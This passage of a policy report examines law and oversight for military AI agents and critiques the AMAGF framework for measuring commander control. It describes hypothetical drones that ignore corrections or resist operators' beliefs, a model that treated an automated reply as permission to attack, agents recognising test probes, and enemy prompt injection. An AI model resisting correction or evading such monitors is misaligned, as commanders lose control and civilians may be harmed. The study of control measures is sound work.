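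The Senate committee's text would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

The requirement to keep target-selection data and logic is the most relevant to a data-fusion agent. If it covered the agent that dismissed the blue clothing as glare, an investigator could find the discarded image, and so could an officer who had enough time before the strike. The provisions deal with military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might cover an agent that only makes recommendations, depending on the final definitions. They would be less useful if the agent's written account of its logic did not match how it reached its answer.

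The Senate text also has weaknesses. It repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific features that a system must have, but it doesn't specify how closely a person must examine each target. Basumallik and colleagues note that it doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

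The bill's future is uncertain. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but the Senate failed to open debate on its version and had not returned to it by 17 November. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and a search in late November found no final text. If Congress does not enact a bill before 3 January 2027, both versions will expire. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate provisions largely follow, is in line to chair the committee that would write a new one.

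## What do international law and other states' rules require?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regulates attacks regardless of what software helped plan them. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it applies to a strike on a truck whether an agent fired the missile or only told an officer which truck to hit. Its duties fall on states and people, so an officer cannot pass them to an agent.

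Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not, but the core of its three main targeting duties (distinction, proportionality and precautions) still binds them as customary law.

### What an agent would have to get right in an attack

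The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck that carried shells yesterday may carry flour today, and a camera may not show the difference. So an agent that recognises trucks perfectly could still recommend an unlawful attack.

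If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires attackers to treat the person as one. It has a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as schools. The agent guarding sector 7, which treated unidentified aircraft as hostile until evidence showed otherwise, would have reversed this presumption for the airliners. The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for doubt, so an agent that writes its own objective might choose one without telling anyone.

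Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An agent could help estimate the harm, for example by calculating how many people are likely to be near a bridge at a given hour. The advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the commander's plans. Destroying the bridge offers a large advantage if enemy tanks will cross it tonight, but a much smaller one if they have already withdrawn.

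An agent that splits an operation into subtasks could also count the same advantage several times. Suppose five strikes together would stop an enemy column, and each is expected to kill six civilians. The law sets no numerical limit, but the commander judges that stopping the column would justify at most ten civilian deaths. If the agent credits each strike with the full advantage of stopping the column, all five would pass the proportionality test, although the operation would be expected to kill 30 civilians. Some states, including the United Kingdom, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so the agent would have to assess the harm from the whole attack too.

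Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warning civilians when circumstances permit. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to verify into four elements. The table applies them to the agent that searches a convoy.

| Element | What the agent would have to do | How it could fail |
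|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Look for evidence against attacking the truck as well as for it | Stops searching once it has enough to answer the order |
| Reliability assessment | Check how old each report is and whether the reports are independent | Counts one sensor reading three times |
| Legal characterisation | Decide whether the facts make the truck a military objective | Treats last year's use by a militia as enough |
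| Individuation | Confirm that the truck in view is the one the evidence concerns | Confuses two trucks after trees hide them |

The Minab strike appears to have been a reliability failure, because the main database was years out of date. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) connects the strike to the duty to verify when AI supports targeting.

Sari argues that the duty to verify targets concerns the actual person or object that an attack will hit, so nobody can fully meet it when activating an autonomous weapon. On this view, an officer who judges that a valley contains only enemy vehicles and releases a munition into it has done much of the verification, but either the machine must do the rest or a person must stay involved. States disagree about how much of the verification a machine may do.

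The Protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive. An agent that acknowledges a correction but barely changes its behavior could make this duty impossible to carry out.

Agents could also make attackers more careful. The law requires only feasible precautions, and software can make more precautions feasible. If an agent can compare a target record with recent maps in seconds, a commander who skips the comparison will find it harder to use lack of time as an excuse.

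### When does an agent need a weapon review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The Protocol doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of states are known to conduct regular reviews. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

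A planning agent might count as a "means" of warfare if it forms part of a weapon system, or as a "method" if it changes how a force fights, though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A headquarters agent is arguably a method because it can change which people a force attacks, even if an officer approves every strike. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2022 that states should review some decision-support systems for similar reasons.

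The argument against requiring a weapon review is that maps, intelligence databases and staff procedures also influence targeting, and armies do not usually review these as weapons. A workable test would be whether officers normally rely on the agent's judgment about who or what is a lawful target. Under this test, an agent that drafts reports would not need a review, but the truck-finding agent would if officers saw only its summary.

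Even if a state reviews an agent before fielding it, the agent may not stay the same for long.

| Change | Reason for a new review | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent may interpret the same order or evidence differently | Its tools and purpose have not changed |
| New tool | The agent may gain a new way to use force | Many tools, such as a weather database, add little risk |
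| New standing prompt | A different definition of "hostile" can change who is attacked | Lawyers normally check such instructions as orders, not as weapons |
| Accumulated memory | The agent may change as much as it would after an update | Nobody has developed or adopted anything new |

Memory is the hardest kind of change to fit under Article 36, because it alters the agent without anyone deciding to do so. A state could review the agent after every change, but a force that used five models, each updated monthly, would then need 60 reviews a year for model updates alone. It would be more practical to repeat the review only when a change could affect which targets the agent recommends or what force it can use. For memory, that would mean checking the agent at set intervals.

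Reviewers generally consider a weapon's intended use in foreseeable conditions, not every possible misuse. They still need to consider prompt injection, because it is foreseeable in war that an enemy will plant false instructions where an agent will read them.

UN negotiators nearly adopted guidance on reviewing modified autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft, included a request that states review changes that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The guidance would have covered many new versions of AI models in weapons, but not those in headquarters software. After the talks, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group needed more time to consider when and how to review them.

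### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which wrote the draft, works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW operates by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The group met for 30 days over three years. On the evening of 4 September, the chair extended the session past its deadline, and the group adopted its final report in the early hours of 5 September.

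The report sets out elements of a possible instrument, an agreed text that may or may not be binding. The elements themselves are not binding. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week, the chair describes five main subjects: what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, how existing law applies, human control and judgment, ways to reduce risk, and accountability.

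The December draft described an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. On the last evening, according to another United Nations transcript, the chair said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", not the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished between a category of targets, from which the machine chooses, and a particular formation that personnel have identified. Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction.

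The chair's reading probably covers an agent that could fire by itself but whose current settings require an officer's approval. A state then couldn't avoid the rules by describing the system as human-approved. It is less clear whether a capability counts if engineers have locked it. The truck-finding agent at headquarters would still fall outside the elements, because it isn't combined with a weapon and an officer selects the target.

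States removed or weakened several provisions shortly before adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes much of this to Russia and the United States. The table compares the drafts with accounts of the outcome from Human Rights Watch, France and the chair.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
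| Changes to mission parameters | No significant changes by the system without a human | Missing, according to France |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Included | Removed |
| Design and development | Included | References removed |
| Manufacturing and stockpiling weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Prohibited, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Paragraph removed |

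The limit on changing mission parameters was especially relevant to agents because they can rewrite their own subgoals. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to keep a provision that only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Turkey said on the last evening that it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had already authorised. Even a strict version would have had to specify whether a new subgoal changes the mission or only the plan.

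In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the final session, the chair explained why he had cut the paragraph on manufacturing. Some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened existing duties. He left the subject for possible later negotiations.

The wording on weapon reviews raised a similar problem. The draft said only that states "should" conduct them, and in March Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out that Article 36 already requires them. By the last evening, the paragraph used "must", but Turkey put on record that each state would follow only its own obligations. Turkey hasn't joined the Protocol, so the stronger wording may change little for it.

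Articles of War, a law blog run by the Lieber Institute at West Point, says the report "does little more than reiterate" existing humanitarian law. This seems right about the duties, but the report's agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon was new, and the United States said such an agreement had "long eluded" the group.

### The October resolution and the two-year mandate

In October, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, described it as a call to negotiate an instrument (Anews). General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and "instrument" does not specify a legal form. The vote therefore shows broad support for negotiations, but the 163 states would not necessarily join a treaty.

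The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028, they are to recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews). Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", though the Associated Press gives the agreed word as "elaborate".

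The main positions differ on whether existing law is enough:

- The United States favours national guidelines over binding international rules (Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). It wants further expert work on applying existing law, and voluntary exchanges about how states do so.
- Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control matters, but wants each state to decide what form this takes, and argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm.
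- China supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. Its September statement did not commit it to a treaty.
- Austria, Brazil, Mexico and other supporters of a treaty argue that more discussion without negotiations will not resolve the remaining disputes. More than 95 states backed a treaty during the Review Conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count that Anews reports.
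- The ICRC (2026) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and had called for treaty negotiations in 2027.

The ICRC's proposal would avoid some of the hardest judgments about distinction. A machine that may attack only tanks does not have to determine whether a person is a fighter, or whether a civilian truck has become a military objective through its use. It could still misidentify a tank or fail to account for people nearby. Armed forces could also no longer use such weapons against many lawful targets, including enemy soldiers and a civilian truck carrying shells.

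The treaty's supporters must choose whether to stay in the CCW or move to the General Assembly. Staying keeps the major military powers involved but lets any of them block a treaty. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, but the states that build the most advanced weapons might refuse to join. A treaty without them could still influence their allies and suppliers, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did, though software is harder to inspect and count than mines.

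None of these proposals would clearly cover the headquarters agent. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), published by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict, warned that states might be missing a chance to align their work on autonomous weapons with broader discussions of military AI.

### Rules outside the weapons talks

The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) with South Korea in 2023. The summits cover decision support as well as weapons, but their results are voluntary. About 60 states endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating states endorsed the outcome, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

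*Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025 by the expert commission that grew out of REAIM, argues that armed forces should consider legal and ethical requirements from the start of development and throughout a system's life. This approach suits agents better than a single review before use, but the report's recommendations are voluntary and don't oblige any ministry to pay for repeated checks.

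The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is more specific. More than 50 states have endorsed it, and its definition of military AI includes decision-support systems. It calls for legal reviews, auditable methods, training against automation bias, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also calls for checks that important safety features still work in systems that keep learning or are continually updated. These checks are close to what an agent with a growing memory needs, but the declaration has no inspectors or penalties.

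NATO adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021, including traceability, reliability and "governability". Governability covers the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. In 2025, the alliance bought a version of Maven Smart System, so the principles now apply to a targeting platform in NATO's headquarters. The principles don't specify how quickly a system must respond to a correction or how much evidence an officer must see.

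The United Kingdom's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, makes named senior officers responsible for applying its ethical principles. It covers AI across defence, so it can apply to a planning agent that no weapons rule would cover. The British government had declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, but in September 2026 it joined the consensus on the UN description, which gives outsiders a clearer standard for judging British systems.

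China distinguished "unacceptable" from "acceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper. Its description of unacceptable weapons builds on five features it listed in 2018: lethality, no human control throughout the process, no way to terminate the weapon, indiscriminate effects, and the ability to evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five, adding an off switch would take it out of the category. A language-model agent would then rarely count as unacceptable, even if it chose targets itself and its operators had no time to intervene. China has not published a detailed directive comparable to US Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries' internal approval rules.

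The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a police force later uses a military agent, the Act can apply to that use. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe also has duties for that model. But the Act doesn't protect a commander, or a civilian near a target, from a purely military agent.

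### How the rules match the six failures

In the table, "addressed" means the rule requires a specific safeguard against the failure. "General" means a broad duty covers the failure but sets no test for it. "Absent" means only the duty to obey the law covers it. The entries apply to an agent that is part of a weapon system, in a state that conducts weapon reviews. They are based on the 2023 version of the directive and on participants' accounts of the adopted UN elements.

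| Failure | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | UN elements | Article 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | General | General | General | General |
| Correction absorption | General | General | General | General |
| Belief resistance | Absent | General | Absent | General |
| Commitment irreversibility | General | Absent | General | Absent |
| State divergence | Addressed | General | General | Absent |
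| Cascade severance | General | General | Absent | Absent |

If the agent only recommended targets from headquarters, every entry under the directive and the UN elements would become "absent". The NSPM-11 entries would stay the same, because the memorandum covers all AI in national security. The Article 36 entries would depend on whether the state treats the agent as a means or method of warfare.

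State divergence is the only entry rated "addressed", and that rating is the most generous one. The directive requires weapon interfaces to give operators clear feedback on the system's status, which is a direct safeguard against state divergence. But a display could show that an agent is working and connected without showing its assessment of a truck.

Correction absorption is rated "general" under both the directive and the UN elements because an off switch can stop a bad plan but doesn't make the agent follow a correction. The UN rating is less certain because it relies on the September draft, which required a way to deactivate the weapon. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France lists this requirement among the provisions omitted from the final text.

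The table marks NSPM-11 as "general" on belief resistance because a system that rejects what its operator knows is hardly "steerable". Article 36 gets the same mark because a weapon that predictably ignored information about civilians at the target would prevent an attacker from cancelling the attack. The directive also requires a legal review, but the table counts this only under Article 36.

The entries for commitment irreversibility depend on which actions need to be limited. The directive limits the time and area of an engagement, and the UN drafts also limited the number of engagements. Those limits could stop a weapon from launching a long series of attacks, but they would not stop an agent from alerting a missile battery and provoking the crew of a boat before anyone fired. Article 36 is marked "absent" because a provocative but lawful sequence of moves would normally pass a legal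 review.

Cascade severance is rated "general" under the directive because testers must look for unanticipated emergent behaviour, which could include drones making one another stop responding. NSPM-11's controllability requirement could also cover this failure if an agency treats the swarm as one system. An Article 36 review could examine the whole swarm too, but a state that reviewed each type of drone separately would miss a failure that occurs only when the drones operate together.

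## Can control be measured and restored during a mission?

American policy and international law require armed forces to keep control of their agents, but they include almost no tests of whether a commander still has control during a mission. In the paper that describes the six failures, Sahoo proposes such a test in detail, the Agentic Military AI Governance Framework (AMAGF). It treats control as a quantity that can rise and fall. Software measures this quantity throughout the mission and restricts the agents when control drops.

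Sahoo argues for measuring control during the mission because earlier test results can go out of date. An agent might carry out 95% of a correction in testing but only 40% after hours of working with contaminated data, and nobody would know without a new measurement.

AMAGF comes from a single-author workshop paper that reports no tests of it. The thresholds and worked scenario are illustrative, and Sahoo acknowledges that the metrics still need calibration. But the proposal is specific enough that its figures can be recomputed, and recomputing them reveals problems that any similar scheme would have to solve.

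### Three parts and five actors

The preventive part covers design and testing. Before deployment, an agent must show that it interprets orders correctly even when testers plant false intelligence. It must also carry out at least 90% of a large correction, such as an order to abort, and at least 60% of a moderate one. During a mission, it must report its confidence, record the source of each belief, and brief the operator at regular checkpoints. If the operator misses a checkpoint, the agent may take only reversible actions until the next successful checkpoint.

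The detective part continuously measures human control with the Control Quality Score and sends the agents small test orders. The corrective part restricts agents as the score falls, repairs their beliefs, and reviews what went wrong. If some drones in a group stop responding, it isolates them, regroups the others, and tries to recover the isolated ones in order of the risk they pose.

AMAGF divides these duties among five actors:

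| Actor | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Build the logs, source tracking and budget accounting, and make sure an agent can't override restrictions |
| Procurement agencies | Test agents before buying them and set the pass marks |
| Operational commanders | Set budgets and checkpoint schedules, watch the dashboard and respond to alerts |
| National regulators | Set minimum standards, audit the tests and oversee reviews |
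| International bodies | Develop shared norms, using anonymised findings from reviews |

This division makes it harder to blame only the nearest operator. If a drone ignores a correction, reviewers also have to consider whether the developer built it badly or the procurement agency set too low a pass mark.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a force fields a system. It recommends that Congress require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. AMAGF partly supports this argument, because what a commander can restore during a mission depends on choices made years earlier. For example, a commander can't remove beliefs that came from a bad sensor unless the developer built the agent to record its sources.

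### Six metrics and one score

Each metric corresponds to one of the six failures and runs from 0, for no control, to 1, for full control.

| Metric | Raw measurement | Normalised metric | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive alignment | IAS = 1 − (1/N) × Σ d(intended meaning, actual meaning) | n₁ = IAS | Below 0.7 |
| Correction impact | CIR = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change | n₂ = min(CIR ÷ CIR target, 1) | Below 0.6 |
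| Epistemic alignment | EDI = largest gap between the agent's and the operator's confidence in any monitored assessment | n₃ = max(1 − EDI ÷ EDI maximum, 0) | Below 0.6 |
| Irreversibility remaining | I_C = sum of the irreversibility scores of all tool calls so far | n₄ = max(1 − I_C ÷ budget, 0) | Below 0.3 |
| Synchronisation freshness | SF = time since the last successful checkpoint | n₅ = max(1 − SF ÷ SF maximum, 0) | Below 0.5 |
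| Swarm coherence | SCS = share of agents that answer the latest test order correctly and follow their last confirmed orders | n₆ = SCS | Below 0.7 |

In the first row, N is the number of orders, and d is the distance in meaning, from 0 to 1, between what the operator intended and what the agent understood. A tool call's irreversibility score runs from 0 for reading a database to 1 for authorising a weapon release. Sahoo does not give values for the target and the two maximums.

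The Control Quality Score (CQS) is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Sahoo uses the minimum because control is only as good as its weakest dimension. With an average, an agent that failed completely on correction impact (0) but scored 1 on the other five metrics would get 0.83, which AMAGF would count as normal.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead measures control as a weighted sum of five components: how well a state understands its system, how well it can predict the system, how well it can override it, how much time it has to intervene, and how well it can audit the system's decisions afterwards. A weighted sum drops further when several components deteriorate together, but someone has to choose the weights, and the paper reports finding no published ones.

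The score determines how much the agents may do. The last column below shows how much of an irreversibility budget of 5.0 an agent would have to use to reach each level if every other metric stayed at 1.

| CQS | Level | What happens | Spent from a budget of 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal | The mission continues with routine monitoring | Less than 1.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Elevated | More checkpoints and test orders | 1.0 to 2.0 |
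| 0.4 to below 0.6 | Restricted | Reversible actions only, with the budget frozen | Over 2.0, up to 3.0 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | Minimal | The agent protects itself and holds position, and needs approval for each action | Over 3.0, up to 4.0 |
| Below 0.2 | Safe state | The agent returns to base, holds position or powers down | Over 4.0 |

Sahoo argues that software outside the agent must enforce these restrictions, because an agent could find reasons to disregard an instruction. The UK AI Security Institute's tests support this, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack.

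### Control probes, belief resets and reviews

Sahoo calls the small test orders control probes. The probes give early warning only if agents ignore minor corrections before resisting major ones, which is plausible but untested. An agent might just as easily obey a trivial order because the order doesn't interfere with its plan, then resist one that does.

Probes have to look exactly like routine orders, or an agent could obey the probes and ignore real corrections. This may be hard to achieve because probes must be inconsequential, unlike most important corrections, and recent models have become good at recognising tests.

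A belief reset is for an agent whose beliefs make it resist correction. In a partial reset, the operator identifies the disputed assessments, and the software resets the agent's confidence in them to neutral. The agent then rebuilds them from sources the operator approves. A full reset replaces everything the agent believes about the situation with a verified baseline, which is safer if many of its beliefs are contaminated but discards a lot of good information. Afterwards, an audit identifies which sources misled the agent, and the other agents are warned about them.

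Resetting a language-model agent may be difficult because its beliefs may be scattered across notes, summaries and messages to other agents. Deleting one entry that contains a false belief could leave behind conclusions the agent drew from it. A test of the reset would have to check whether the false belief comes back.

A reset also can't undo what the agent has already done. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. Once an agent has taken an action it can only compensate for, a better model or prompt can't avoid the burden of doing so. The paper argues that engineers can reduce this burden only by changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps. For the agent on the disputed coast, engineers could add a command that puts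 a missile crew on alert without switching on the crew's radar.

AMAGF requires a post-incident review whenever the score falls below 0.6. Investigators reconstruct events from the agent's logs, identify the causes, assign responsibility among the five actors, and update the standards. Sahoo would keep technical details classified but tell civilian overseers about the incident, who was accountable, and what changed.

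### The eight-drone scenario, recomputed

Sahoo illustrates AMAGF with the hypothetical river mission used earlier to introduce correction absorption. Each of the eight surveillance drones has an irreversibility budget of 5.0, the group has a collective budget of 25.0, and checkpoints are due every 15 minutes.

When three drones accept false sensor data at minute 23, an alert prompts the commander to order more frequent checkpoints and send those drones a probe. At minute 28, one of them mostly ignores her order to disregard the false target, and the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions. At minute 33, she orders a partial belief reset for the disobedient drone, and an audit flags the false source. By minute 45, the group is back to normal.

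| Minute | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | n₆ | CQS | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | Normal |
| 23 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Elevated |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.58 | Restricted |
| 33 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Elevated |
| 45 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.86 | Normal |

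The score at minute 28 is 0.58 because epistemic alignment (n₃) is 0.58. It would be the same if correction impact (n₂) were perfect, so Sahoo is wrong to write that it reflects the compound effect of belief resistance and correction absorption. If epistemic alignment had stayed at 0.64, the score would have too, and the software would not have restricted a drone that was ignoring most of an order. A dashboard could deal with this by also counting how many metrics have dropped sharply.

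Another problem is that the correction metric's implied target changes. At the start, a correction ratio of 0.92 gives a metric of 0.92, which implies a target of 1.0. At minute 28, a ratio of 0.4 gives 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6.

If the target had been 1.0 throughout, the score at minute 28 would have been 0.40, at the bottom of the restricted level, and the absorbed correction would have determined it. If the target were 0.6 throughout, the alert would not sound until an agent carried out less than 36% of a correction, although certification requires at least 60% for a moderate correction. Sahoo says correction impact was below its alert threshold at minute 28, but it was 0.67 and the threshold is 0.6.

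The recovery is possible only if someone replenished or enlarged the irreversibility budget, which AMAGF allows the commander to do but the scenario doesn't mention. At minute 33, the remaining budget (n₄) is 0.71, which means a drone has spent 1.45 of its 5.0. Spending can only accumulate, so without such a change the score could not have risen above 0.71 by minute 45, and the group would still have been under elevated monitoring.

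Swarm coherence (n₆) should also have fallen at minute 28, from 1.0 to 7/8 (about 0.88), because one drone was not following its orders. This would not have changed the minimum, but it shows how little a single drone affects the metric. In a group of 100, swarm coherence would stay above 0.8 with 19 drones out of control. Other metrics might detect those drones, depending on whether the software uses the worst drone's figures or an average, which Sahoo doesn't specify.

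### Agreement is not accuracy

Epistemic alignment measures whether the agent agrees with the operator, not whether either of them is right. If the commander had also believed the false sensor data, this metric would have been close to 1 and the group would have continued as normal. An agent that relied on the same outdated record as the officers who approved the Minab strike would have agreed with them, so the score could have stayed high throughout without triggering a review of the strike.

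An agent can also score badly on this metric when it is right. Suppose a drone correctly identifies a missile launcher with 95% confidence, but enemy deception has left the commander only 5% confident. The epistemic gap is 0.90. The scenario's starting figures imply a maximum gap of 1, so epistemic alignment is 0.10. The drone then enters its safe state and may fly home.

The same calculation suggests that the scenario understates how far the score could fall. At minute 28, the gap was 0.42. If the misled drone was 90% confident in the false target, the commander must have been 48% confident in it, although she had just told the drones to disregard it. If she had been only 5% confident, the gap would have been 0.85 and the score would have fallen to 0.15. All eight drones could then have abandoned the crossing, unless the software applied the safe state only to the drones that disagreed with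 her.

Sahoo's main answer is to require agents to flag disagreements, show the conflicting evidence and ask for guidance, so the commander can change her mind. He leaves mistaken or compromised operators to separate monitoring, but none of the six metrics measures the operator's reliability. After each mission, armed forces could at least compare the agents' and operators' assessments with what turned out to be true. That would help them judge when a disagreement should stop an agent and when it should prompt the commander to reconsider.

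### How could software score interpretation live?

Interpretive alignment is the hardest metric to compute during a mission. Before deployment, a panel can write down what each test order means, and evaluators can compare the agent's interpretation with that meaning. A commander who gives a new order under pressure will not usually write down what it means, so there is usually nothing to compare the agent's interpretation with. Sahoo gives live values between 0.91 and 0.95 in a scenario but does not explain where they come from.

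Averaging also hides rare but serious errors. If an agent interprets 19 of 20 orders perfectly and gets the other completely wrong, it scores 0.95, the same as the drones at the start of the scenario. The error would be serious if the misread order was the one to abort. A force could require a perfect score on a short list of critical orders and use the average for the rest.

One practical approach is for the agent to state its objective briefly, including the purpose, end time and limits, and for the commander to confirm it. Software can then check whether later plans and tool calls still fit that objective. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed framework for overseeing agents in general, similarly logs an agent's goals, plans, intended tool calls, confidence and results, and compares the agent's evolving goals with its declared ones.

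This measures drift from the declared objective, which may already be wrong. In the sector 7 example, the agent thought its objective was to keep out hostile aircraft, while the commander wanted to protect helicopters until dusk. If she approved the agent's statement without noticing the difference, the agent could follow it perfectly and show no drift. Confirming the objective at the start therefore matters more than monitoring the agent afterwards.

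Software can also learn how an agent normally pursues a given goal, and raise an alert if its behaviour changes while the goal stays the same. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) used 1,033 synthetic scenarios to test a system that includes this kind of monitoring. The system detected 99.8% of the violations but blocked only about 58% of the attempts as they happened. Gemini models generated the scenarios and judged the results, so real agents might be harder to monitor. In war, a sudden change in behaviour may also be the right response to a new threat.

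### What can an irreversibility budget count?

AMAGF's irreversibility budget limits how much irreversible action an agent can take. Every tool call adds its irreversibility score to a running total. When the total reaches the budget, the agent must stop and ask a human to authorise more. The agent must also show in advance which calls it plans to make and how much of the budget it expects them to use, which could help a commander see that she is heading towards a choice she doesn't want.

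The Control Quality Score undermines this design because the remaining budget is one of its six metrics. If a drone has a budget of 5.0, its score drops below 0.6 after it spends just over 2.0. It may then take only reversible actions, so it can't use the rest of its budget. It also can't recover by behaving well, because its spending never goes down. The low-budget alert would sound only after the drone had spent more than 3.5, when it would already be at the minimal level.

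In the scenario, the remaining budget fell from 0.98 to 0.88 in the first 23 minutes. If these figures refer to a single drone's budget, at that rate the drone would reach the restricted level and trigger a mandatory review after about an hour and a half, without any enemy action or mistake. To let a drone use 5.0 before restricting it, a commander would have to set the budget at 12.5. A simpler solution would be to remove the budget from the score and enforce it separately.

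The most direct published critique of AMAGF, *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), argues that simply adding up costs, as AMAGF does, suits a few closely supervised agents but not large fleets whose agents react to the same events. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, for a company that could tolerate $250,000 of exposure a day. When a price alert gave every agent a reason to buy, each order passed its own check, but total exposure averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the limit.

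Mohammadi instead proposes a shared account that trusted software manages outside the agents. Before each purchase, the software reserves a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or recovery, and blocks the purchase if the total would exceed the budget. This kept exposure within the limit in all 300 simulated runs. In AMAGF, the agent keeps the running total itself and pauses only after reaching the limit, so an agent at 4.9 could take an action that adds 1.0 and finish at 5.9. AMAGF also has a collective budget for a group of drones, but the total is still a simple sum.

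The shared account worked only when its estimates were right:

- When the software charged half the true amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit.
- When it charged four times too much, it allowed only 5% of the proposed spending.
- When a shared event made losses much harder to recover, 59% of runs exceeded the limit while the account still appeared safe.

The last problem has a close military parallel. An enemy may treat one missile battery switching on its radar as routine, but if ten do so within a minute, it may conclude that an attack is coming, and switching the radars off won't remove that impression. Scoring each battery's action separately would understate the risk. Mohammadi found that raising the charges during such an event helped only if the software detected the event almost immediately.

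Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that can't be measured in the same unit. A commander might have one budget for munitions and another for actions the enemy can see, but would still have to decide how large each should be.

Some dangerous combinations of actions are easier to handle with rules about sequences. Wang and colleagues use rules that cover several of an agent's steps, such as one requiring a manager's approval within 60 seconds of a bank transfer. A military version could require an officer's approval before an agent switches on a radar within ten minutes of labelling a boat hostile. Such rules can catch only the combinations that someone thought of in advance.

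### How much work does this give the commander?

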